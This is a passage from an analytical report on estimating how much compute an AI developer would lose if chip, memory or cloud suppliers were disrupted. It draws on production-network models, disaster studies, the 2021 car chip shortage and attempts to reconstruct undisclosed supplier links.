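Diem and colleagues consider the third row the most realistic. The 32 firms have nearly identical scores because about two-thirds of them depend on one another, so the failure of any one stops the rest. The remaining third supply that core, and some of them are small. The 32 firms differ in size by a factor of up to 10,000, so a ranking by sales would miss several of the most critical companies. Among the other firms, size and risk are closely related, and Hulten's rule works better as a rough guide.

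The group also changes quickly. Only 20 of the 32 riskiest firms in 2016 were still in it a year later. A firm can enter by gaining a critical customer or leave when that customer finds a second supplier, so even a year-old network map may no longer show which firms are riskiest.

The 23% comes from a simulation with no inventories, no imports and no new suppliers. The missing imports would be the most serious gap for AI compute, because Taiwan's tax records might show TSMC's local suppliers but not how ASML, SK Hynix and a cloud provider in Virginia depend on one another. Diem and colleagues also assign each company a single product. Samsung makes memory, phones, and chips that other companies design, so their model could wrongly show a missing phone part reducing Samsung's memory deliveries.

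The index also calculates losses from supply and from demand separately, so it misses how a shortage of one input can reduce demand for others used with it. If A makes half as many chips for lack of wafers, it needs only half as much memory, and the memory makers lose orders even though their own supplies are intact.

An analyst can adapt the method to a developer by replacing the weights in the last formula. If each cloud's weight is its share of the developer's incoming compute, and every other firm's weight is zero, the index measures the developer's exposure. *ESRIcascade.jl* (Devetak and Klimek, 2026) presents free software that accepts such weights. The software also lets the user set any firm to partial capacity, such as 50%, and separate losses passed on by suppliers from those passed on by customers.

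The newer program adds a third class of inputs that have no effect in the short run, and comes with a table, based on an industry survey, that classifies the inputs of 616 industries. It calculated the index for every firm in an artificial economy of 100,000 firms in 7 minutes, while the older program took 16 hours. That speed makes little difference for a single run on the few dozen companies behind one developer, but it helps when testing thousands of combinations of failures and assumptions.

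### Adding inventories

The rounds in these calculations have no fixed length, so the calculations show how far a shortage spreads but not when it arrives. Hiroyasu Inoue and Yasuyuki Todo built a model that runs in daily steps and gives each firm a stock of every input. *The propagation of the economic impact through supply chains*, the lockdown study whose ordering rule appeared earlier, uses this model. Its stocks cover nine days of production on average, a figure calibrated on Japan's 2011 earthquake.

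Each day, a firm's production is

production = min(remaining capacity, orders received, output that the scarcest input allows)

A firm's available input includes its stock, so a shortage has no effect until the stock runs out. In *Lockdowns need geographic coordination* (2021), a firm rebuilds its stock by ordering what it uses plus one-sixth of the gap between its stock and its target. It can buy more from existing suppliers of the same input but can't add new ones.

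For a steady shortage, the delay is

days until output falls = days of stock ÷ share of deliveries missing

If designer A starts with nine days' stock of each input, its wafers last 9 ÷ 0.5 = 18 days and its memory would last 9 ÷ 0.3 = 30 days. A works normally for 18 days, and then its output halves. By then it has used 5.4 days of its memory stock. The stock then grows again, because A receives 70% of its usual memory but uses only 50%.

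Stocks also explain why a shortage usually reaches customers more slowly than a fall in orders reaches suppliers, as *Do economic effects of the anti-COVID-19 lockdowns in different regions interact* (2020) points out. A firm that stops producing can cancel its orders at once, while its customers can draw on the stock they hold. Under the ordering rule, a firm with no stock left orders 1 + 9/6 = 2.5 times its normal daily amount, so its suppliers face a surge in orders just as they try to recover, even if final demand hasn't changed.

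An analyst modeling AI chips should adjust the nine-day average. Nvidia held an estimated two to three weeks of high-bandwidth memory in January 2026, which would have lasted seven to ten weeks if deliveries had fallen by 30%. The model's daily steps also leave out the months a wafer spends in production, so the analyst has to add those delays separately.

### What industry data hide

Most countries publish input-output tables for industries but no data on links between firms. Calculating how a shock spreads from these tables alone requires assuming that every firm buys and sells like the average firm in its industry. *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2023) measures how large the resulting errors can be.

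The first example is an invented network of 11 firms in five industries. In each of two scenarios, a different firm in the second industry fails completely, removing 25% of that industry's output. One failure cuts the first industry's output by 25% and doesn't affect the fifth, while the other cuts the fifth's output by 33% and doesn't affect the first. A calculation from industry-level data can't distinguish the two failures, so it estimates the same losses for both: 12.5% in the first industry and 16.7% in the fifth.

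Diem and colleagues then used records for 243,399 Hungarian firms. They estimated how far each firm's capacity fell in early 2020 from the number of employees it lost, and followed the resulting shortages through the network. The firm-level calculation gave a loss of 11.5% of national output, while the same shock applied to the industry table gave 9.6%. They also generated 1,000 artificial shocks that kept the size of the shock to each industry the same but varied which firms it hit. The firm-level losses ranged from 10.5% to 15.3%, while the industry table gave 9.6% every time, underestimating the largest loss by 37%.

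The industry table overestimated losses for some industries, in one case by 150%, and underestimated them for others. Its largest underestimate, 59.5%, was for makers of computers, electronics and optical products. This industry is the closest to AI hardware, although Hungary's electronics firms are a poor model of TSMC or Nvidia. Such errors arise partly because firms in the same industry differ so much. On average, two of them had only 23.5% of their purchases and 19.3% of their sales in common, measured by the industries they traded with.

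The effect of merging firms also depends on the type of production. When Diem and colleagues assumed that no input was essential, the firm-level losses ranged only from 9.5% to 10.8%, although estimates for individual industries still varied widely. Merging firms therefore distorts estimates of the total most when some inputs are essential, as they are for accelerators.

The invented developer shows the same problem. If designer A sells 60% of all accelerators and its output halves, an industry table correctly records a 30% loss overall but applies that figure equally to every cloud and developer. The developer in the example actually loses 40%, while a competitor that rents only from cloud X loses 50% and one that rents only from cloud Y loses 25%.

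Firm-level data also contain errors, especially missing links, but even an incomplete list of a single developer's actual suppliers is probably a better starting point than an industry average.

### Choosing between 23% and 40%

The two answers differ only in how easily designer A can replace one input with another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity is 0 if inputs only work in fixed proportions, and infinite if any input can fully replace another. A standard formula, which Baqaee and Farhi also use, covers the cases in between:

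A's output level = [0.4 × 0.5*ʳ* + 0.3 × 0.7*ʳ* + 0.3 × 1*ʳ*]^(1/*r*), with *r* = 1 − 1/elasticity

The numbers 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 are the cost shares of wafers, memory and everything else. The numbers raised to the power *r* are the fractions of each input that A still receives.

| Elasticity of substitution | A's loss of output | Developer's loss of incoming compute |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (cost weighting) | 29% | 23% |
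| 1 | 32% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 36% |
| 0 (both inputs essential) | 50% | 40% |

Every row except the last uses the cost shares, which makes those results sensitive to prices that have nothing to do with physical dependence. Replacing the invented shares with Epoch AI's shares of spending on accelerator components gives a cost-weighted loss of 18% for early 2024 and 21% for late 2025. The loss rises only because memory's share of spending grew, even though chips needed memory just as much in 2024.

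Over a few months, 40% is the better answer, because A can't turn extra memory into wafers. Cloud Y, however, can keep running the chips it gets from its unaffected designer. The calculation should therefore add up sources that can replace one another and take the minimum across inputs that can't. How well another designer's chips can replace A's depends on the developer's software.

Whether inputs are weighted by cost or treated as essential also affects which repair looks most useful. Under cost weighting, restoring all of A's memory would cut the developer's loss from 23% to 16%. If inputs are essential, restoring memory would not reduce the loss, because A would still have only half its wafers, but raising wafer deliveries from 50% to 70% of normal would cut it from 40% to 24%. An analyst who relied on cost weighting could therefore use reserve money or stock on the wrong input.

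Over longer periods, firms have more ways to adjust. Elliott and Jackson distinguish four horizons, which suggest different methods.

| Horizon | What can change | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Short run | Nothing | Scarcest essential input, with fixed suppliers |
| Medium run | Prices and the division of scarce goods | Scarcest essential input, after goods have moved to their most valuable uses |
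| Long run | Also where people work | Hulten's theorem, if the shock is small |
| Very long run | Also how firms make their products | An elasticity above 0, with Baqaee and Farhi's correction for large shocks |

These horizons have no fixed lengths. Elliott and Jackson cite evidence that firms can hardly replace one input with another within a quarter but can do so somewhat within a year. The short run probably lasts longer for accelerators than for most goods, because a designer needs many months to adapt a chip to another foundry. With enough time, A could design an accelerator with fewer memory stacks, which would raise the elasticity a little but make the chips slower.

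Large changes could come as early as the medium run. AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor output in 2025, so half the total would have been enough for every accelerator, provided chip designers could outbid phone makers and factories could switch production. Memory would then have been A's scarcest input, and the developer would have lost 80% of 30%, or 24%. This nearly matches the cost-weighted figure, but only by coincidence. The 24% estimate assumes that TSMC gives priority to whoever pays most, which it doesn't appear to do, and AI chips have taken up more of its capacity since 2025.

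Cost shares do have a proper use, which is to estimate the effect of a price rise when the input is still available. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, states the rule for small changes:

percentage rise in a product's cost = input's share of the cost × percentage rise in its price

If memory makes up 30% of A's costs and the price of memory rises by 10%, A's costs rise by about 3%. Gallium, a metal, makes up a negligible share of a chip's cost, so even a large rise in its price barely changes that cost. But China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, and a chip that needs gallium can't be made without it. Akimitsu concludes that the danger from such inputs is losing the supply, which their cost share can't measure.

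Presenting 23–40% as a range of uncertainty would therefore be misleading, because the lower figure describes a designer that can replace wafers with memory. A better short-run range would treat both inputs as essential and vary what is uncertain, such as how many wafers A receives. If A gets between 40% and 60% of its usual wafers, the developer loses between 32% and 48% of its incoming compute. If that compute would have provided a third of everything the developer uses over the period, the developer's exposure is between 11% and 16%.

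## Checking the estimates against past disruptions

In the invented case, the developer lost 23% or 40% of its incoming compute depending on how easily a chip designer could replace missing inputs. Past disasters give some evidence on how easily firms do this. An earthquake or hurricane damages some suppliers and spares others, for reasons unrelated to their customers. Researchers can therefore compare the customers of damaged suppliers with similar firms whose suppliers escaped:

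effect = change in growth at customers of damaged suppliers − change in growth at similar firms

Suppose that after a hurricane, sales growth falls from 10% to 6% among customers of the suppliers it hit, and from 10% to 8.5% among other firms. The estimated effect of the supplier disruption is −2.5 percentage points, and the other 1.5 points of the decline reflect something that affected both groups, such as a recession. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if growth would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, and if the hurricane didn't affect the customers in some other way, such as by flooding their own factories.

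### Three studies of damaged suppliers

In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) examined 41 US disasters between 1978 and 2013 that each caused more than $1 billion in damage. They identified suppliers from company reports that named customers accounting for more than a tenth of sales, which gave them 2,051 customer firms. To keep a disaster from hitting both a supplier and its customer, they dropped every pair with headquarters less than 300 miles apart.

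Damaged suppliers' sales growth fell by 3 to 5 percentage points for three quarters. Their customers' growth fell by 2 to 3 points, with the largest drop about a year after the disaster. Customers that weren't trading with the supplier when the disaster struck showed no such drop, so a general slump in the region is unlikely to explain it.

The suppliers provided about 2.5% of their customers' costs. Weighting a 4-point fall at the supplier by that share gives a 0.1-point fall at the customer, but the measured fall was 2 to 3 points, or 20 to 30 times as large. Treating the input as essential gives a fall of up to 4 points, which is much closer to the measured one.

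The effect also depended on what the supplier made. When the damaged supplier's industry sold mostly differentiated products, which have no standard market price, customers lost 4 to 5 points. Otherwise they lost about 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Foundry work and high-bandwidth memory are clearly differentiated products.

Customers of suppliers with large inventories felt the loss about a quarter later, as the formulas for spare stock predict. The affected customers' other suppliers, which the disaster hadn't hit, also lost 3.8 percentage points of growth. Memory makers could lose orders in the same way if TSMC stopped supplying processors.

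In *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (2015), Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar used monthly customs records to follow the US operations of Japanese companies after the March 2011 earthquake and tsunami. These operations got about 22% of their inputs by cost from Japan, compared with 1% for other firms. The researchers compared the Japanese-owned operations with other multinationals, weighted to match them in size and industry.

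By June, the average Japanese-owned firm was importing about $4 million less in parts per month than its earlier trend implied. Its output fell by nearly the same percentage as its imports, and in the same months, so stocks of parts can't have given it much protection. But no monthly production figures exist for these firms, so Boehm and colleagues used the firms' exports to Canada and Mexico as a measure of output. If firms cut those exports first to keep American customers supplied, the study overstates the loss of output.

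*Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2021) traces the effects of the same earthquake within Japan, using a credit agency's records on 750,237 firms. It counts how many supply links separated each firm from the disaster area and compares the annual sales of closer firms with those of firms at least five links away.

| Position relative to firms in the disaster area | Change in sales growth (percentage points) |
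|---|---|
| Direct customers | −3.8 |
| Customers' customers | −2.8 |
| Four links downstream | −2.1 |
| Direct suppliers | −3.1 |
| Suppliers' suppliers | −2.1 |
| Four links upstream | −1.0 |

Power cuts could have produced a similar pattern, because firms near the disaster area were more likely both to lose electricity and to trade with firms inside it. But western Japan's largely separate grid kept running, and direct customers there still lost 4.3 points. The effect disappeared when the researchers shuffled the supply links at random.

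The firms inside the disaster area lost only 3.3 points, less than their direct customers. However, Carvalho and colleagues compared the disaster-area firms with the rest of Japan, where many firms had also lost sales, and compared the customers only with remote firms. The smaller figure therefore doesn't mean that the shock grew downstream.

The size of the effect also depends on the sample. Among single-plant firms, direct customers lost 2.3 points. In a 2014 draft of the same study, Carvalho, Nirei and Saito found a negative effect on customers that was too small to distinguish from chance. The later version is more convincing because it separates firms by their distance in the network, but its 3.8 figure is still imprecise.

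Carvalho and colleagues also offer a rare comparison of a predicted loss with an actual one. In their model, the disaster lowers Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points, and growth actually fell by about 0.43 points. Without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the predicted loss is only 0.21 points. This is only a partial test of the model, because the researchers estimated its elasticities from sales after the same earthquake. Growth could also have changed for other reasons that year.

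### How easily firms replaced what they lost

Each study implies an elasticity of substitution. Putting these values into the earlier formula for chip designer A gives the invented developer's loss.

| Evidence | Time firms had to adjust | Elasticity between inputs | Developer's loss of incoming compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| US disasters | About a year | Near 0 | About 40% |
| Japanese-owned firms in the US | Up to six months | 0.2 | 32% |
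| Other US firms using Japanese inputs | Up to six months | 0.42–0.62 | 27–28% |
| Firms within Japan | One year | 1.18 | 25% |

The first value is less direct than the others because Barrot and Sauvagnat didn't estimate an elasticity. They found that the drop in customers' growth was about half as large as the drop in their damaged suppliers' growth. This is slightly more than the paper's model predicts even when inputs can't replace one another at all.

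Carvalho and colleagues attribute the gap between their figure and the much lower ones from Boehm and colleagues to the time firms had to adjust. According to a summary of the 2014 draft, firms with partners in the disaster area tended to form new trading links, which takes time. But time can't be the whole explanation, because the US disasters also played out over about a year. The kind of supplier probably matters too. The Japanese figure averages over all suppliers, including many that a customer could easily replace, while most of what foreign-owned firms import into the United States comes from within their own corporate group and is often made only for them.

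A developer that runs its models on one type of chip probably resembles the Japanese-owned firms. But none of these studies compared wafers with memory, so they are no reason to abandon the 40% estimate for the first few months of a chip shortage.

### Chip shortages, a factory fire and two earthquakes

The car industry's chip shortage of 2021 is the best-documented case of a lack of chips limiting production of another product. Carmakers cut their chip orders early in the pandemic, and by the time car buyers returned, foundries had given the capacity to makers of phones and computers. The consultancy AlixPartners published several forecasts of the damage, which can be compared with a later estimate by S&P Global Mobility.

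| Date | Cars lost in 2021 | Lost revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 (forecast) | 2.2 million | $61 billion |
| May 2021 (forecast) | 3.9 million | $110 billion |
| September 2021 (forecast) | 7.7 million | $210 billion |
| Later estimate | More than 9.5 million | Not stated |

The January forecast was too low by a factor of more than four. Some of the error came from events nobody could have included in January, such as Covid outbreaks at packaging plants in Malaysia and a freeze that closed chip factories in Texas. Even the final figure is an estimate, because it depends on how many cars the industry would otherwise have built.

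Still, the shortage is a clear test of cost weighting. The industry made about 77 million cars and light trucks in 2021, so it lost about 11% of what it could have made. Chips accounted for roughly 2% of a car's cost. Under cost weighting, the largest possible loss would have been about 2% of output, even if every chip delivery had stopped.

A fire at Renesas, a major maker of car chips, made the shortage worse and shows how long a factory takes to recover. It broke out on 19 March 2021 at the company's factory in Naka, Japan. Production resumed after 29 days but didn't return to its earlier level until day 97. In April, Renesas had expected to reach that level by the end of May, about three and a half weeks too early. If output rose in a straight line between the two dates, the factory lost

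29 + (97 − 29) ÷ 2 = 63 days of production

or more than twice the length of the closure. An analyst who counted only the days when the factory was shut would have missed over half of the loss.

The two recent Taiwanese earthquakes did far less damage to chip production. After the magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its machines working again within 10 hours and all of them by the end of the third day. It estimated its loss at about NT$3 billion after insurance. The January 2025 earthquake was weaker, at magnitude 6.4, but it struck closer to TSMC's factories in Tainan and cost the company NT$5.3 billion. Distance from the factories evidently mattered more than magnitude. Each loss was less than 1% of TSMC's revenue for the quarter.

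After the second earthquake, TSMC warned that its revenue for the quarter would be near the bottom of its forecast range of $25.0 billion to $25.8 billion. It reported $25.5 billion, slightly above the middle. The formula for spare stock fits this case too. A three-day stoppage would not use up a month of stock, so the formula predicts no missing deliveries, and developers reported none. But almost any method would have predicted a loss near zero, so these earthquakes are weak evidence of how well the formula would work for a halt lasting months.

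The memory shortage of 2026 tests a different part of the calculation, the estimate of which buyers run short. *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk* (Hur and Samtani, 2026) cites an April forecast that memory prices would rise by another 50% in a single quarter. In December 2026, the market researcher IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% that year and shipments to fall by about 14% (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*). IDC also said that supply agreements and AI orders took about half of all memory capacity.

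Phone makers therefore bore much of the shortage. This fits a market in which memory makers fill reservations first and sell the rest to whoever pays most, but poorly fits proportional rationing, in which every buyer's supply is cut by the same share. We can't tell from this how much compute the AI developers lost, because nobody has published how much memory they would have bought at normal prices.

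### Forecasting company results from a supplier network

Hur and Samtani tried to predict how disruptions in the chip supply chain affect companies' finances. They built a network of 15,186 companies and trained a model on quarterly data from 2010 to 2024, including financial statements, trade flows, news events and about 8,600 natural and industrial disasters. The model forecasts changes in revenue, inventory and profitability one and two quarters ahead for 116 semiconductor firms.

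The model first combines each company's accounts with conditions in its home country, then adjusts the result using information from companies up to two links away. It weights suppliers, customers and owners separately, because trouble at a supplier may not have the same effect as trouble at a customer. Finally, it looks for patterns across blocks of eight quarters. Hur and Samtani tested it on the last six quarters of the data and compared it with 13 other models.

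| Model | Average revenue error, one quarter ahead | Average revenue error, two quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | $545 million | $692 million |
| Blocks of quarters, no network | $228 million | $313 million |
| Blocks of quarters, simpler network | $246 million | $295 million |
| Hur and Samtani's model | $174 million | $282 million |

Most of the improvement over linear regression comes from processing the quarters in blocks, a step that doesn't involve suppliers. Adding a simple network worsened the one-quarter forecasts but improved the two-quarter ones. The full model had the lowest error in every comparison, but its lead in forecasting revenue shrank from 24% one quarter ahead to 4% two quarters ahead.

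These margins may not be reliable. Hur and Samtani ran each model once and haven't yet tested whether the differences could be due to chance. They also didn't report the error of the simplest forecast, which is that nothing changes from one quarter to the next. Because they measured errors in dollars, a few giant companies may dominate the average. Missing one company's revenue by $4 billion, about as much as Nvidia's grew in a typical quarter of the test period, adds $34 million to an average over 116 firms. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the full model's lead over the next-best model is only $54 million.

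The study shows only correlations. Nvidia's sales may help predict a supplier's sales because both companies benefit from the same demand for AI, and a model that has learned this could still be badly wrong about the effects of a factory fire. Separating the effects of shared demand from the effect of one company on another would require the kind of comparison used in the disaster studies. Hur and Samtani plan to test the model against actual disruptions.

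Revenue is also a poor measure of compute. In a shortage, a memory maker can ship fewer chips at higher prices and report record revenue. The disaster studies have the same weakness, though Barrot and Sauvagnat found that industries' physical output fell along with revenue.

### Share prices as a faster test

Accounts appear months after a disruption, while share prices react within days. An event study measures that reaction:

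abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movements

Barrot and Sauvagnat added up these returns for 1,082 cases in which a disaster hit a company's supplier but not the company itself. From 10 trading days before the disaster to 40 days after it, the customers' shares lost 1.1%. The damaged suppliers' shares lost 2.5%. Investors apparently expected some sales to be lost for good rather than delayed, since the customers' shares fell.

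An effect of 1.1% is visible only in an average over many cases. If a share's abnormal return varies by 2.5% a day (an assumption), it varies by about 18% over 51 days:

2.5% × √51 ≈ 18%

Averaging 1,082 independent cases shrinks the noise from ordinary price movements to about 0.5%, just small enough to make the effect detectable. With a single company and a single disaster, that noise would hide the effect.

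A shorter period reduces the noise but can still include unrelated news. Nvidia's shares fell by 17% on 27 January 2025, six days after the second Taiwanese earthquake, when investors were alarmed by the cheap and capable models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. An estimate of the earthquake's effect based on two weeks of Nvidia's share price would mostly have reflected the news about DeepSeek.

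Share prices also reflect expected profits rather than compute. A shortage can raise a chipmaker's profits, and Alphabet's share price depends on advertising as well as TPUs. OpenAI has no listed shares. Event studies are therefore more useful for identifying which companies investors consider vulnerable than for measuring a developer's loss.

### Whether the results apply to AI developers

The disaster studies could detect effects of 2 or 3 percentage points because they covered so many firms. In Barrot and Sauvagnat's sample, sales growth had a standard deviation of 37.5 points. If growth varied by as much among AI developers, comparing five affected ones with five others would give a standard error of

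37.5 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 24 points

An analyst could distinguish an effect from chance only if it approached 50 points. Even that comparison is impossible for a halt at TSMC, because every developer depends on the company, leaving no comparison group.

Fast growth also makes disruptions hard for outsiders to detect. Suppose a developer plans to quadruple its compute in a year, but every delivery arrives a month late. Its compute grows by 256% instead of 300%, so it ends the year with 11% less than planned. An outsider would need to know the plan to notice the shortfall.

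Companies' past accounts don't help much either. Hur and Samtani's model needs a complete 60-quarter record for each firm it forecasts. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so even a full set of its accounts would cover less than half that period. Google and Meta have long records, but these mix AI with much larger businesses.

The studies' percentages describe firms that lost a supplier accounting for a few percent of their costs, so they shouldn't be applied to developers. Barrot and Sauvagnat warn against extending their results to larger shocks, because firms may prepare more carefully for those. In 2026, though, preparation was expensive and spare chips were scarce, so a developer might fare worse than the firms they studied.

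Weighting inputs by cost failed for US companies hit by hurricanes and for carmakers short of chips. In both cases, the missing input was cheap but hard to replace. These results support treating processors and memory as essential when estimating a developer's loss over the first few months.

Small disruptions that hit only one developer, such as a late data centre or a cancelled cloud contract, offer the best chance of checking such an estimate. The analyst can write down the predicted loss and its date in advance, then compare them with what the developer and its suppliers later report. After several such events, the errors would show whether the method tends to overestimate or underestimate losses.

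## Allowing for undisclosed suppliers and out-of-date figures

A prediction of lost compute can be wrong even when the method is sound, because the supplier list is incomplete or its figures are old. If a supplier is missing, the analyst will overlook any disruption there. If a figure is old, the analyst will give the right supplier the wrong weight. These faults need different remedies. Updating the figures won't uncover a supplier that nobody has disclosed, and even a complete list of Anthropic's suppliers from two years ago would leave out SpaceX.

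### Suppliers that no contract names

TSMC and the memory makers contract with chip designers rather than with Anthropic, and they have hundreds of suppliers of their own. A buyer often knows little about companies two levels up its supply chain, because suppliers treat their sources as trade secrets and confidentiality clauses forbid them to share names. Filings may confirm that a contract exists but omit its volumes and prices.

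Electricity supply chains also have hidden levels. Some of Anthropic's planned sites will rely on their own gas-fired generators, according to Global Data Center Hub, and Anthropic has guaranteed up to $500 million of a US data-centre operator's power contract. An analyst who identifies only the building's owner would miss the company that supplies the gas.

The quartz around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, is a well-documented case from much further up the supply chain. Two companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, mine and purify it. By common estimates, they produce 70–90% of the world's supply of the purest grade. Other firms make the quartz into crucibles, in which wafer makers melt silicon before drawing it into ingots and slicing it. Less pure quartz would contaminate the silicon.

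Hurricane Helene flooded the town in late September 2024, and both companies stopped work. Sibelco was shipping again about two weeks later. No major chipmaker reported losing output, probably because firms along the chain held stocks, so the flood is weak evidence of what a stoppage lasting many months would do. The quartz is six supply links away from an AI developer, passing through a crucible maker, a wafer maker, a foundry, a chip designer and a cloud provider. A list of suppliers built from the developer's contracts would include only the cloud provider.

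### Estimating the missing links

Researchers can estimate undisclosed links from industry totals, from the traits of firms, from trade records or from text. With industry totals alone, the simplest assumption is that every buyer divides its purchases among sellers in the same proportions:

estimated sales from A to B = A's total sales × B's total purchases ÷ total market sales

Suppose SK Hynix makes half of the world's high-bandwidth memory and Nvidia buys 69% of it, as Epoch AI estimated for 2025. The formula assigns 34.5% of the world's supply to sales from SK Hynix to Nvidia, so Nvidia gets half of its memory from SK Hynix.

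The same totals are also consistent with SK Hynix providing anything from 28% to 72% of Nvidia's memory. SK Hynix makes 50% of the supply and other buyers take only 31%, so between 19% and 50% of the supply must go from SK Hynix to Nvidia, which buys 69% in total. The range describes Nvidia's purchases as a whole, and one developer's chips might all contain memory from the same maker. Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* that methods of this kind may recover a network's overall shape but can't reliably measure how much one firm depends on another.

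Machine learning can use the traits of firms to predict undisclosed supply links. A model trained on known links learns which kinds of firm tend to trade with each other, then estimates the probability that each remaining pair does. Researchers test such a model by hiding some links in a known network and counting how many it recovers.

In 2023, Luca Mungo and colleagues used three datasets to test a model that predicts which firms supply each other. One dataset came from Ecuador's value-added tax records, which are close to a complete list of sales between registered firms. The model, which combines many small decision trees, beat three simpler methods on all three datasets. It relied mainly on firms' industry, location and size. When it was trained on one dataset and applied to another, it still did better than chance, but by much less than when it was trained and tested on the same dataset.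 The result across datasets is more relevant to AI chips, because nobody has a complete network of chip firms to train a model on.

A model that scores well in such a test can also produce many false links. For example, 10,000 firms with 40 suppliers each have 400,000 real links among about 100 million possible ones. A model that finds 80% of the real links and wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs will produce 320,000 real links and 996,000 false ones, so about three-quarters of the links it flags are false. If researchers tested the same model on equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, about 99% of the links it flagged would be real.

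Trade records can prove individual supply links, including some that neither company has announced. A US ship manifest names a cargo's sender and receiver, but companies can ask US customs to withhold their names, and the public manifests don't cover air freight, which carries many finished chips.

### A chip-industry network built from websites

Köse and colleagues mapped the semiconductor industry from companies' own web pages. They began with 21,245 firms in the business database Orbis whose descriptions contained words such as "wafer" or "lithography". Of these, 8,538 had their own websites. The researchers collected about 170 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, covering 2015 to 2025. They kept pages that linked to another chip company's site and contained a word such as "supply" or "partner".

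A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then read the remaining pages and recorded whether one firm supplied, owned or partnered with the other. The researchers instructed it to record nothing when the text was ambiguous. The network connects more than 1,300 firms over the whole period, and in 2024 it had about 820 firms and 3,340 links.

People also labelled a sample of pages by hand. Of the pages that the model marked as containing a relationship, 88% did contain one. The model found 70% of the pages that contained a relationship, or 65% when it also had to get the type and direction right. These figures measure only how well the model read the pages it was given, so they don't show how many real relationships never appear on a website.

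A comparison with S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database, gives some idea of that. For the 493 firms that appear in both sources, S&P has 3,031 supply links, the websites yielded 1,692, and only 380 links are in both. Köse and colleagues stress that 78% of the links they found are missing from S&P. The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many links neither source contains, using a method that biologists use to count fish by catching them twice:

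total links ≈ links in S&P × links from websites ÷ links in both

That gives 3,031 × 1,692 ÷ 380, or about 13,500. The two sources together contain 4,343 different links, so about two-thirds of the total would be missing from both. The estimate assumes that the sources are independent and that every recorded link is real. Well-known relationships are more likely to appear in both, which would make the true total higher than the estimate. If 12% of the website links are false, the estimate falls to about 11,900. Some links must also have ended long ago, since S&P's data go back to 1996.

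Common Crawl contained no pages from TSMC, an especially serious gap that was apparently caused by a technical fault. Köse and colleagues noticed this and collected TSMC's press releases and news pages themselves, so TSMC's links come from a different kind of text than other companies' links. Anyone using an automatically generated map should check by hand that it includes the most important suppliers.

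The researchers also compared their network with OECD figures on trade between countries and found a correlation of 0.64. This is weaker support than it seems, because they used firms' revenues to convert links into trade volumes. Part of the agreement may only reflect that large economies trade more.

The map has no contract values or volumes, and it treats Samsung's many businesses as one firm because they share a website. It is best used to find firms to investigate. These could include Asian suppliers that Cen and colleagues' English-language search missed, though Orbis covers large firms better than small ones.

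Supply links also change quickly. Köse and colleagues cite tax records in which around 55% of links turn over each year. At that rate, if all links were equally likely to end, about a fifth would last two years. A foundry relationship surely lasts longer than most of the purchases in tax records, but a map of smaller suppliers may be badly out of date within a year.

### How old a figure is when an analyst uses it

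A figure starts to go out of date as soon as the period it describes ends. Large companies listed in the United States have 40 days after a quarter ends to file a quarterly report and 60 days after the year ends to file an annual one. A database company then copies the numbers, and a researcher may take another year to publish a study based on them. Some published figures are older still, probably including the 92% figure for Taiwan's share of advanced chip capacity.

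The delay can be longer for a company about to list its shares. The latest accounts in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, ended on 30 June and were 118 days old when filed. The amendment of 2 November replaced them with accounts to 30 September, which were 33 days old.

How much this matters depends on how fast compute is growing:

understatement = 1 − 1 ÷ *g*^(age in years)

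Here *g* is the factor by which compute grows in a year. Michael Parekh, drawing on reporting by The Information, gives Anthropic's data-centre capacity as 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and 5 gigawatts in 2026. If both are year-end figures, *g* is about 3.6. A 118-day-old capacity figure would then be 34% too low, and a 33-day-old one 11% too low.

Spending figures are older than they look because they cover a whole period. Anthropic's third-quarter spending reflects mid-August on average, so the figure is about six weeks older than its end-of-September date suggests.

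A supplier's share of a developer's compute stays the same if all suppliers grow at the same rate, but they rarely do. Suppose one cloud provides 600 megawatts at the end of June and another provides 400. If the first doubles by October and the second doesn't grow, the first cloud's share rises from 60% to 75%. An analyst still using the June figures would understate the damage from losing that cloud.

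### Why Anthropic's commitments seemed to jump in a week

Forlini reported on 26 October that Anthropic had committed $542–567 billion to future compute and infrastructure. A week later, the amendment gave $895.4 billion, an apparent increase of $328–353 billion. Most of the difference may be because the two totals include different things.

The October filing left the overall total blank, as Global Data Center Hub noted. Forlini's total combined $417 billion of commitments with the separate estimate of $125–150 billion for later TPU capacity. The filing's three other figures are $265.6 billion of minimum purchases, $321.4 billion of leases that had not started and about $245 billion from agreements after June. They add up to about $832 billion, but they partly overlap, so the sum is an upper limit.

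The table moves from one total to the other. It assumes that the amendment's total leaves out the TPU estimate.

| Step | Change ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Forlini's total | | 542–567 |
| Leave out the TPU estimate | −125 to −150 | 417 |
| Use all three figures from the October filing | Up to +415 | Up to 832 |
| Net change between the two filings | +63 or more | 895 |

The middle two steps change only the definition. Together they account for up to $265–290 billion, about four-fifths of the apparent increase. The remaining amount, about $63 billion, is the net effect of new or larger contracts, payments made in the meantime and any other differences in what the two filings include. If the October figures overlap by $100 billion, the change in definition accounts for only about half of the increase, and the remainder rises to $163 billion.

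Very little of that change can be traced to a named supplier. The combined minimum for Google, Amazon and Microsoft rose from $269.4 billion to $276.2 billion, entirely because of Google's contract. That $6.8 billion rise is about 2% of the apparent increase.

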